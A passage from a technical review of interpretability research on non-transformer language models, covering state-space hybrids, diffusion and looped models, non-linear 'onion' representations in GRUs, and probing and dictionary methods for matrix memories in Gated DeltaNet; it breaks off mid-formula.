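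These results give some support to the view that the function-vector test was applied in the wrong place. If Mamba-2 spreads a function over many heads, ranking heads one at a time will underestimate all of them. But Llamba was trained to imitate Llama layer by layer, and its retrieval heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. It may have inherited a division of labour that a Mamba-2 model trained from scratch wouldn't develop. The study includes no pure Mamba-2 model trained without a transformer teacher.

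In hybrids, the retrieval results agree with the function-vector results. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, chosen for their importance to MMLU. The model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, although every recurrent layer still worked, while its score on tests of knowledge stayed at about 70%. Disabling the ten heads ranked highest on dictionary lookup lowered the MMLU score by only two points, so evidence that a model uses a head for one retrieval task doesn't necessarily apply to another. This favours Harding's practice of tying a representation to a task.

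The findings are also useful for designing models. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba in which each layer had learned separately from Llama. It scored 33% on MMLU, and replacing one recurrent head with Llama's aggregate head raised this to 44%. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses single-head ablation to help design a hybrid.

### Diffusion models and masked positions

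A diffusion language model fills in masked text over several passes. In each pass it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps some of its predictions and masks the rest again. It can use ordinary transformer layers, but Barez and colleagues point out that many interpretability methods treat the predicted next token as the sign of what a model is doing. A diffusion model predicts many tokens at once, so it has no single next token.

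Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to drop the assumption that one autoencoder suits every position, because the vector at a masked position starts from a blank rather than a word and must get its information from the surrounding text. They therefore trained separate autoencoders for masked and unmasked positions at each of six layers. For comparison, they also trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, which generate text from left to right.

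A common check on a dictionary is to replace the activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and measure how much the model's prediction error grows:

$$\Delta L = L(x \leftarrow \hat{x}) - L$$

A small increase suggests that the dictionary preserves the information the later layers use. In the early layers of both diffusion models, $\Delta L$ was sometimes negative when the dictionary used few features at a time, so the model predicted better with the reconstruction than with its own activation. Left-to-right models showed this effect weakly or not at all.

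A negative value makes the check harder to interpret. The dictionary must have changed something that affects later layers, perhaps by removing noise, so it doesn't simply describe the original computation. The components that Mohan and colleagues amplified in Mamba raised the same problem.

Steering also had to change, because an edit made in one pass of a diffusion model may be lost in the next. Wang, Jiang and colleagues therefore added a feature's direction in each of 30 passes. They scored the result as $S = C + 0.3P$, where $C$ measures how much more the text expresses the feature's concept and $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity, so a loss of fluency lowers the score. Dream scored higher than Qwen at five of the six layers with either its masked or its unmasked dictionary. At the deepest layer, Dream scored 0.29 with the masked dictionary and 0.38 with the unmasked one, while Qwen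 scored −0.02.

This is good evidence that the features can influence what a diffusion model writes, but weaker evidence that they work better than features in left-to-right models. The experimenters matched the length of the text and the range of steering strengths, but they applied the edit to Dream at every position in every pass, including positions it had already filled. A fairer comparison would also match the total amount of steering.

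The dictionaries also show that a position's features change between passes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap between the most active features at the same position in consecutive passes. The features changed relatively little when the model filled positions in random order, but changed more and then settled when it started with the words it was most confident about. So a claim that a diffusion model represents something at a position also has to specify the pass.

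Changes between passes complicate the misrepresentation criterion. Suppose the activation at a masked position marks "Paris" in an early pass and "Lyon" in a later one. Both activations may be correct if their content is the model's best guess so far, but at least one is wrong if their content is the word that belongs in the gap. Training scores each prediction against the word in the original text, so Shea's theory would probably favour the second interpretation.

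### Looped models and the choice of reader

A looped model applies the same layers to each token several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, runs two layers once, then repeats the next four (16 times in the experiments below), and ends with two layers called the coda. A looped model passes its state from one loop to the next at the same token, whereas Mamba passes its state from one token to the next.

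Each layer therefore has several activations per token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, warn that a standard recording tool keeps only the activation from the last loop, without raising an error. They treat every application of a layer as a separate layer, which gives Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68. *Inside the Loop* (2026) does the same when probing small looped models that follow a chain of links, using a separate probe for every layer application and every step of the chain.

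Even with the right activation, two lenses can disagree about it. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn simple arithmetic questions and decoded its state $s$ after each layer. They used both the logit lens and a coda lens, which first runs the state through Huginn's own closing layers $C$:

$$\text{CodaLens}(s) = \text{LogitLens}\big(C(\text{Norm}(s))\big)$$

After the first of the repeated layers, the logit lens gave digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". After the fourth, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits.

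The coda receives the fourth layer's output at the end of the last loop, so the coda lens decodes that output much as Huginn would. The first layer's output goes to the second layer, and neither lens imitates how the second layer processes it. A lens can still find information in the first layer's output, but a failure to find it is little evidence about what the second layer can use.

Lu and colleagues also looked for a hidden chain of reasoning. To solve $2 \times 3 + 1$, for example, Huginn might compute 6 in an early loop and 7 in a later one. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both became readable within the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. This is evidence against a simple step-by-step process, but they didn't change the intermediate result to see whether the final answer changed too.

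*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) avoids the conflict between lenses by reading activations only at the end of each loop, through the model's own output path. Every loop ends at the same place in the network as the final loop, so the method doesn't have to assume that the output layer can read activations from elsewhere in the network. In six of the eight models tested, including four versions of Ouro, the top prediction after the first loop was already the final one for 76–89% of answer tokens. In Huginn the figure was 33%, and it took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

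*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that its lens readings on looped models don't establish that the models use what the readings show.

### Does a reading mean the same in every loop?

Looped models use the same weights in every loop, and in some of them a single probe or lens may come close to working for all loops. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Huginn and two other models, each repeated layer soon settles on its own nearly constant activation for a given token. Wang and Reid fitted Jacobian lenses aimed at the ends of different loops in Huginn. Lenses at the same distance from their targets were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991.

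Ouro's activations kept drifting in Blayney and colleagues' tests. Shared weights also don't guarantee that each loop performs the same computation. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a small model to take eight steps along a path in a graph using only six loops. Readings after each loop showed that the model moved quickly along the path in some loops and slowly in others, and that its answer then stayed fixed even when it ran for longer.

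Wang and Reid traced one prompt, "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", through Ouro. In the first loop, their lens returned only words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second it returned "Italy", which remained readable in the third and fourth. But a lens designed to carry content from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3 lost "Italy", although both points contained it. A single lens aimed at Ouro's final output returned punctuation throughout the first three loops.

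The likely cause is Ouro's training, which applied the output layer at the end of every loop. This pushes each loop to turn its results into something close to words, which the next loop then translates back into another form. Blayney and colleagues also saw signs of this. In Ouro's later loops, the logit lens became less accurate in the early layers and recovered towards the end. The content survives from loop to loop, but its form changes, so a linear lens can't track it across the boundary between loops.

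Huginn passes its state on without this conversion. In a prompt about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third loop to the last. But each lens worked only within one or two loops of its target, so Wang and Reid needed one for every loop. Concepts had seemed to accumulate over the loops when they used only four lenses, but that trend came from uneven distances between the activations and the lenses' targets, and it largely disappeared with a lens for every loop.

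### Edits that the next loop repairs

The usual way to test whether a model uses a representation is to change an activation once and check the output. In the looped model Ouro, later loops can undo the change. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in the middle of a computation, such as one country with another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they made the replacement in loops 2, 3 and 4 together, close to the 42% they measured in the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B. When they edited only one loop, the answer changed to match in 21% of trials for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4.

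The single edits failed for different reasons. After unsuccessful edits in loop 2, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to rank 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops had evidently recomputed the original answer. Edits in loop 4 had no later loops to undo them, but they failed because the original answer was already too well established.

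Deleting a direction from a looped model's state may not change its answers, even if the model uses that part of the state, because later loops can rebuild what was removed. When Wang and Reid removed a single concept's direction in loop 2, Ouro still gave all 42 of the answers it had previously got right. When they removed the ten directions that best reconstructed the state, it gave only 6 of the 42, while removing ten random word directions did little damage. Ouro therefore uses this part of the state but can rebuild a small missing piece of it. To test the use criterion in such a model, a researcher has to repeat the edit in every remaining loop or edit enough directions that the next loop can't reverse the change.

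Huginn complicates the tests because every loop receives the encoded prompt again. When Wang and Reid cut off this input from the eighth loop onwards, the median rank of the answer they were tracking fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to about 40,000. This test alone could be misleading because Huginn was never trained with the prompt cut off, so they also swapped the encoded prompt for that of a prompt differing by one word. Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when the swap came as late as the twelfth of 16 loops.

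Although "Tokyo" is readable in loop after loop, Huginn recomputes it each time from the encoded prompt rather than storing it the way Mamba stores a name from earlier in a text. This also explains why Olszowiec and colleagues could add noise fifty times as large as Huginn's starting state with little effect on its answers, while noise four times as large as Ouro's starting state ruined its answers. Huginn's starting state is random anyway, whereas Ouro's is its only copy of the prompt.

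## What if information is stored by size instead of direction?

Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all work with directions in activation space, and so do most experiments that delete or swap part of an activation. Researchers justify these tools with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode properties as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

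In the strong form of the hypothesis, a network encodes every property it uses as a direction, while in the weak form it encodes some properties this way. One exception refutes the strong form, but it's hard to see what could refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, the place in the model, the property and the data. Each claim should also specify whether the model uses the property or whether the property can merely be decoded there.

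Most successful experiments need only the weak form. If adding a direction makes a model write in French, that result holds whether or not the model represents other properties as directions. Negative results depend on the strong form, because a researcher who concludes from a failed linear probe that a network doesn't represent a property is assuming that the network would have used a direction if it represented the property at all.

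### Repeating nine tokens

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, report a counterexample to the strong form. They trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. After reading the sequence and a start signal, the network must output the tokens in order, receiving its own previous output as input at each step. The smallest networks, with a state of 48 numbers, repeated 95% of sequences without error. Those with 64 numbers repeated 97%, and larger ones 100%.

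When the input ends, the state must contain every token and its position, because the network has no other record of them. Csordás and colleagues tested whether each position has its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. These directions may not line up with individual units, so they used a variant of distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation $R$ of the state. They also learned which rotated coordinates belong to which position, and allowed some to belong to none.

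Suppose the network has read "p d q c" in one run and "b r a s" in another. To replace the first and third tokens, the experimenters compute

$$\hat{h} = R^\top\big(m \odot R h_{\text{other}} + (1-m) \odot R h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $m$ is 1 for the coordinates that belong to the first and third positions and 0 for the rest. The network then continues from $\hat{h}$. If the subspaces are right, the network should output "b d a c". Training adjusts the rotation and the assignment to produce the expected output as often as possible, while the network stays fixed.

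This worked only in large networks. Csordás and colleagues next tried subspaces for pairs of adjacent tokens, which would help a network that can look up its last output to find what comes next. Finally, they tried an edit that uses no separate subspaces. It replaces the token at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference between two learned vectors, one for the new symbol and one for the old:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

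Each symbol has the same vector $e$ at every position, and only the scale $s_j$ changes. The table shows how often each edit produced the right sequence, in percent.

| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each adjacent pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

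The top and bottom rows are not quite comparable, because the position test replaces about half the tokens at once and the scaled edit replaces only one. But the pair test also replaces one token at a time, and it still failed in the two smallest networks. The search was strong enough to work in at least some small networks. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs, the pair test succeeded 95% of the time.

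The scaled edit also works in the largest networks, where each position clearly has its own subspace, so its success alone doesn't show that a network stores positions by size. The evidence that the small networks do is that the scaled edit works in them and both subspace searches fail.

### How gates make layers

A GRU's update has the same form as the simplest Mamba update, in which a gate $g_t$ sets the share of new material and keeps $1-g_t$ of the old state. But a GRU mixes in a proposal $u_t$ instead of the input itself. In the 1,024-unit networks, the gates closed sharply, at different times for different units. Each group of units stopped changing after a particular token, which gave that token its own subspace. In the 64-unit networks, all the gates closed gradually and together.

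Suppose the gates are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 for three successive tokens, and ignore that $u_t$ also depends on the old state. After the third token, the first has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 0.80. The second has a weight of about 0.10 and the third 0.01. All three are stored in the same units, but at different sizes. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the largest layer to get at the next one.

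A state that consists of a single number can store several symbols at different scales. For example, three symbols, each +1 or −1, can be stored at scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence (+, −, +) then gives $1 - 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91$. To read the symbols back, we start with the sign of 0.91, which is positive, so the first symbol is +. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, so the second symbol is −. Adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, so the third is +.

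A linear probe on a single number is just a threshold. From lowest to highest, the eight possible totals are −1.11, −1.09, −0.91, −0.89, 0.89, 0.91, 1.09 and 1.11. The second symbol is − for the lowest two, + for the next two, − for the next two and + for the highest two. The best threshold, for example 1, gets six of the eight right, so a linear probe scores 75% on the second symbol even though the number determines all three symbols exactly.

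Swapping subspaces fails here too, because the state has only one coordinate and copying it from another run replaces all three symbols. A scaled edit can change one symbol without changing the others. For example, adding 0.2 to 0.91 gives 1.11, which changes only the second symbol, to +.

The scales have to shrink fast enough for the largest remaining layer to outweigh all the smaller ones combined. If each scale were 0.6 times the previous one, (+, −, −, −) would give $1 - 0.6 - 0.36 - 0.216 = -0.176$, and we would misread the first symbol. Any factor below 0.5 avoids this. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with a factor of 0.4, and it learned to repeat sequences perfectly. At that rate the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, so numerical precision eventually limits sequence length.

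The GRU peels off the layers as it generates its output. The largest layer determines the first output, which the network receives back as input and uses to remove that layer from its state. The next layer is then the largest, so it determines the second output.

### When the test fails but the representation is there

The onion representation meets Harding's three criteria as well as most of the examples so far. The state contains the information, since the network can repeat the sequence from it. The network uses that information, since a scaled edit to one token in the state changes that token in the output. After the edit, the state represents a symbol that was never in the input, so it can misrepresent the input. But a linear test would find no representation of the token at each position in the 64-unit networks.

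Using a more flexible probe doesn't solve the problem. On the final state of the 64-unit networks, a linear probe was right 1% of the time, and a small neural network that predicted the whole sequence at once was right 4% of the time. A newly trained GRU decoder reached 98% when it received its own outputs but only 25% when it didn't. A probe that removed the layers one at a time reached 97%. The probe needs to work in steps, as the network does, or it can miss information that the network uses.

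Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion to small networks' lack of room for separate subspaces. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a network using separate subspaces must distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position, while an onion needs only 30 directions at different scales. This fits the pattern across sizes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the 64-unit networks that never received their own outputs also repeated every sequence, and a linear probe could read 89% of their states. So 64 units are enough for a mostly linear solution. Small networks seem to adopt the onion when feedback makes its layers easy to remove. Recurrence alone doesn't produce it, since GRUs with more units, or without feedback, learned linear codes for the same task.

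A follow-up suggests that size is only part of the code. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied an LSTM with 128 units that repeats English words one speech sound at a time. Later sounds changed the state by smaller amounts, as in an onion. But the direction of the change also turned from one position to the next, so the same sound at distant positions changed the state in nearly unrelated directions.

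Momeni and colleagues tested whether the network uses this rotation by editing single sounds to turn real words into invented ones. Swapping a separate subspace for each position never produced the right output, and swapping subspaces that covered two positions produced it 17% of the time. An onion edit succeeded in 63% of cases, and an edit that both shrinks and rotates succeeded in 72%. The rotation helped most from the fourth position onwards, where size alone no longer separates the positions well. They call this code a spiral. They studied only one network, but Csordás and colleagues' GRUs may not have stored position purely by size either. The scaled edit used on those GRUs let each unit shrink at its own rate, which changes a vector's direction as well as its length.

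Momeni and colleagues found a similar decline in size in the human auditory cortex. As a word went on, the response changed less from one sound to the next, and the predictability of the sounds did not explain this. The recordings can't show whether the brain uses the decline.

### Circles and Othello boards

Linear tools can handle some patterns that look non-linear. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie on a loop, with Monday next to both Tuesday and Sunday. No single direction can capture a loop, but a flat circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so an experimenter can find the plane with a rotation and swap the values in it between runs. Lee and colleagues nevertheless count circles as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis. Circles are counterexamples only if the hypothesis requires one direction per property, while the onion is a counterexample even if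 the hypothesis allows several.

The shape of a loop matters for steering. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama's activations from one weekday to another. The model's answer passed through the days in between when they followed the loop, but jumped between non-adjacent days when they took a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports that straight-line steering produces less natural predictions than steering along a curve. However, Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the answer, not an intermediate quantity used to compute it. A model may also contain a loop without using it to calculate. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition.

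Numbers form more elaborate shapes. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examined addition and multiplication in three pretrained models. Where the evidence strongly favoured one shape, it was either a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the number. But 81% of the traced shapes seemed to come from related quantities, such as the digits of the numbers being added. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four tests, which checked whether a quantity was decodable, had a definite shape, had that shape independently of related quantities, and affected the output. These shapes lie in linear subspaces too. Editing at most five directions had about 61% of the effect of editing the full set of directions the probe found.

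A linear encoding can look non-linear if researchers probe for the wrong property, as happened with the Othello network. Li and colleagues first read its board with non-linear probes, because linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate. Lee and colleagues recount that Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and accuracy rose to 99%. Because the players take turns, a direction for the current player's pieces represents black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe can't use it to identify colour.

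The onion might also prove linear under a better choice of property. Testing for pairs of adjacent tokens supported a linear account of the 256-unit networks, but not of those with 48 or 64 units. Nobody has yet proposed another property to test.

### Do large language models have such codes?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) said there was no known case of a pretrained large language model non-linearly encoding a causal variable (a quantity in a proposed algorithm that affects the result). By late 2026 there is at least one candidate. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports a non-linear feature that affects the behaviour of two pretrained chat models, where a linear map trained in the same way has almost no effect. This casts doubt on the 2025 statement but doesn't clearly refute it, because flexible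 non-linear maps can locate almost anything, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) warns. The loops and helices don't refute it either, since they lie in linear subspaces. In none of these cases is information stored by size, as it is in an onion representation.

There are two reasons to expect onions to be rare in transformers. First, a transformer has a KV cache, so it doesn't need to pack a sequence into one vector. Second, its layers normalise their input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that normalisation makes the computation depend far more on an activation's direction than on its size, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Size still matters, though. In the experiments of *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), changing direction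 and changing size impaired different abilities.

Normalisation would also preserve some of the information stored by size. It rescales the whole vector, so it would erase the total size of an activation but keep the ratios between the layers of an onion. Csordás and colleagues' peeling probe normalises the state before it reads each layer, and they found that this made the probe much quicker to train.

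Csordás and colleagues suspect that large models also lack space, because they have to handle an enormous number of properties in a relatively small residual stream. However, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a linear code can hold grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

State-space models such as Mamba are a more likely place to find onions, because they also have a gated state of fixed size. If a gate stayed at 0.9, three tokens would end up with weights of 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9, which is an onion with the newest token outermost. Csordás and colleagues think onions could emerge in state-space models, but they didn't test any of these models. They also point out that an onion suits a network that recalls a sequence in order or in reverse. A language model often has to retrieve one particular item from far back in a text, which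 in an onion would require removing every larger layer first.

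## Can the matrix memory of a recurrent model be read and edited?

The small GRUs had to store a whole sequence in 48 or 64 numbers. Many recurrent layers in current language models store far more numbers, arranged in matrices. In the hybrid model Qwen3.5-2B, each recurrent head has a matrix of 128 × 128 numbers, and the 18 recurrent layers together hold about 4.7 million numbers. A layer can store pairs of vectors in such a matrix and use one vector in a pair to look up the other.

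### Storing pairs in a matrix

Like attention, the simplest matrix memory, which *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes, computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ for every token, but it adds their outer product to a single matrix $S$ instead of giving each pair its own entry. A later token reads the matrix with a query $q_t$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The outer product $k_t v_t^\top$ is a table in which each row is the value multiplied by one number from the key. Suppose the memory is empty, and a token writes the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0). The next token writes (−1, 2) under the key (0, 1). The memory is now

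$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query (1, 0) returns (3, 1), and the query (0, 1) returns (−1, 2). A query between the two keys, such as (0.8, 0.6), returns a blend of the two stored values, $0.8 \times (3, 1) + 0.6 \times (-1, 2) = (1.8, 2)$, which no token wrote to the memory.

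The memory keeps pairs fully apart only if their keys are perpendicular, and two dimensions can have at most two such keys. With 128 dimensions the limit is 128, so once the memory holds more pairs than that, some keys must overlap. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) calls these overlaps memory collisions. Mamba-2 limits the interference by multiplying the whole matrix by a gate $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before each write. If the gate were 0.5 when the second token arrived, the first row would shrink to (1.5, 0.5), and the query (1, 0) would return only half of the first value. But the gate weakens every stored pair equally, including those the model still needs.

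Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models, can also erase what it has stored under one particular key:

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, the keys have length 1, and $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value the layer replaces. If we ignore fading and a new token writes (5, 5) to the matrix above under the key (1, 0) with $\beta_t = 0.5$, the layer halves the old value to (1.5, 0.5) and adds (2.5, 2.5). The query (1, 0) then returns (4, 3), and the value under the other key does not change.

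Yang and colleagues write this rule with the rows and columns exchanged, so the value comes first. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) notes the difference and puts the key first, as here. Either order works if reads and writes both use the same one.

### What can be read from the matrices?

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, gave Qwen3.5-2B invented personal histories, each containing one of four private facts. They trained a linear classifier on 384 histories and tested it on 128 others with different wording. The classifier received only 8,192 of the numbers in the matrices (0.174%), each reduced to a whole number from 0 to 8. It identified the fact 83.6% of the time in one run and 89.1% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. After 24 turns of conversation about other things, the same classifier was right 42.2%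 of the time, against 21.1% for control histories in which another fact had replaced the original.

They also tested whether the model uses what its matrices hold. They took 384 pairs of histories that differed only in the rule for answering one command, kept the attention cache from one history and inserted the matrices from the other. In every pair, the model's scores moved towards the answer that the inserted history called for, by 1.811 logits on average. This is evidence that the matrices carry the rule and that the model uses it. However, the classifier had identified this rule only 35–41% of the time, so the best evidence that the matrices carry information concerns different properties from the best evidence that the model uses them. The swap also replaced the entire recurrent memory, so it doesn't show which part carries the rule.

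A classifier can also read things that the model can't retrieve. Afendulev and colleagues' hybrid models never managed an exact lookup from the recurrent state alone. Using only that state, they tended to report that "sleep" had been on a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream". They also tended to accept "sunlight" after a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight", but rarely did so if only one of its two parts had appeared. With only the attention cache, they rejected such words. Reading a blend of overlapping pairs could produce these errors, though nobody has traced them to particular keys. Whatever their cause, the errors show a recurrent state leading a model to report something false about its input, as the misrepresentation criterion requires.

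Most of what fills the matrices depends little on the text. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, examined all 1,728 recurrent heads of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The values a head writes share a large component, which builds up in the matrix as a single outer product that they call the state sink. In the median head, the sink accounts for 75% of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared entries). Removing the sink from every head at the end of a prompt raised the prediction error over the next 512 tokens by 0.073 nats per token, but replacing each sink with its average over other prompts raised it by only 0.002.

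The model therefore needs a sink, but it hardly matters which prompt the sink comes from. A researcher who only deleted it could have mistaken it for an important memory of the text. Ma and colleagues find that it works as a constant offset that also sets the scale of everything else the head reads. The rest of the memory is mostly short-term, with a typical time scale of about 17 tokens in the median head, although it exceeds 100 tokens in 28% of heads. It is also compact, since six directions hold 90% of its energy in the median head. This agrees with *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026), which reports that the state of pretrained models can often be halved with only a modest loss in prediction.

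### A dictionary of writes

To find out what a single write does, a researcher might want to replace it with an item from a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream can't supply the replacement, because its items are vectors and a write is a matrix. The researcher could flatten each matrix into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary autoencoder on those lists, but its items could then be any matrix, and most matrices are not the outer product of one key and one value. In the example above, the rows (3, 1) and (−1, 2) are not multiples of each other, so no single write could have produced both. A flattened item can combine as many as 128 writes, and replacing one write with it would change the memory in a way that no single token can.

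Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, therefore makes every item an outer product of two learned vectors, one for the key side and one for the value side, so an item takes 256 numbers to specify instead of 16,384. Young trained these dictionaries on the recurrent states of Qwen3.5-0.8B as it processed 5,000 web passages. Each head's dictionary had 2,048 items, with at most 32 active at a time. In the head Young studied most, only 316 items remained in use after training.

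The main experiment replaces one write. At a given token, Young takes the active item with the largest weight $a_i$ and puts it in place of what the model wrote. With the key side $w_i$ first, the edit is

$$S_t' = S_t - \beta_t k_t v_t^\top + a_i\, w_i v_i^\top$$

The model then continues from $S_t'$. Young measures how much its predictions differ from the unedited model's, using KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical. For comparison, Young also tries deleting the write without replacing it, and replacing it with a random item at the same weight. The table gives median divergences for one head in each of three layers.

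| Layer | Learned item | Write deleted | Random item | Learned item beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned item did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions, and at 88.1% of 2,500 positions in a version of the test for Mamba-2-370M. The rate varied little with the choice of head, ranging from 82.6% to 93.2% across the 15 usable heads in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

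The replacement is still far from exact. With the learned item in place, the model's top prediction changed at about 40% of positions, compared with 63–70% after deletion. These effects are surprisingly large for one write in one head, and they are hard to reconcile with Young's finding that, over 20 passages, deletion at every position where a large group of items was active raised the prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token.

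### Is deletion a fair comparison?

Replacing a value with almost any sensible alternative might work better than removing it and leaving a gap. Gated DeltaNet's update rule makes the gap worse because it erases part of the old value before writing the new one. Subtracting $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ removes the new value without restoring the old one, so the memory under that key holds less than if the token had written nothing.

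How closely an item resembled the original write hardly affected how often it beat deletion. Young measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Items with a similarity above 0.30 beat deletion 92.7% of the time, compared with 91.5% for items below zero. If the test measured how well an item reproduces a write, the second group should have done much worse.

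The state sink may explain this. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the component shared by a head's values accounts for 60–99% of their energy, depending on the layer. If Qwen3.5-0.8B is similar, an item could beat deletion by restoring some of this shared component, without capturing anything about the token. Young subtracts the average state before training the dictionary, which may reduce the problem. A stricter baseline for learned items would replace each write with the head's average write, which carries no information about the text, instead of deleting it.

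The main result also didn't require the matrix-shaped dictionary. Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened states and reduced its reconstruction to the single outer product that fits it best. On layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, this method beat deletion 91.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the matrix-shaped items. The matrix-shaped dictionary did help in Mamba-2, where it scored 82.9% and the ordinary autoencoder method scored 76.3% in an earlier run of the test.

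In three other models, replacement did no better than chance.

| Model | Similarity of the best-matching group of items to the writes | Item beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.262 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 0.058 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.152 | 48% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 0.180 | 45.3% |

The dictionary for the 4B model reconstructed the state more accurately than the one for the 0.8B model, so poor training isn't the obvious cause. Young's explanation is that training rewards a good reconstruction of the whole state, while the test requires an item that matches the latest write. DeltaNet fits this account. It erases but has no gate that makes the whole memory fade, so its state reflects the entire history and carries little information about the most recent token.

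Young attributes differences between architectures to the form of their writes to memory, describing Mamba-2's write as diagonal and Gated DeltaNet's as an outer product. This contrast is doubtful, because Yang and colleagues give Mamba-2's update as $\alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, where the write $v_t k_t^\top$ is also an outer product. The two Qwen models also gave opposite results despite sharing a design, so a single success or failure of this test is weak evidence about an architecture.

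When Young retrained the dictionary from other random seeds, fewer than 1% of items reappeared with a similarity above 0.9, so a claim that one particular item is a unit of the model's memory would need stronger evidence. *WriteSAE* is also a preprint by a single author, who did most of the tests on one head of one small model.

### Predicting the effect of a write

A matrix memory has a simple enough structure that we can calculate roughly what a write should do later. Young's formula for the change in a token's logit is

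$$\Delta \ell_{\text{tok}} \approx G\,(w_i \cdot q_t)(v_i \cdot u_{\text{tok}})$$

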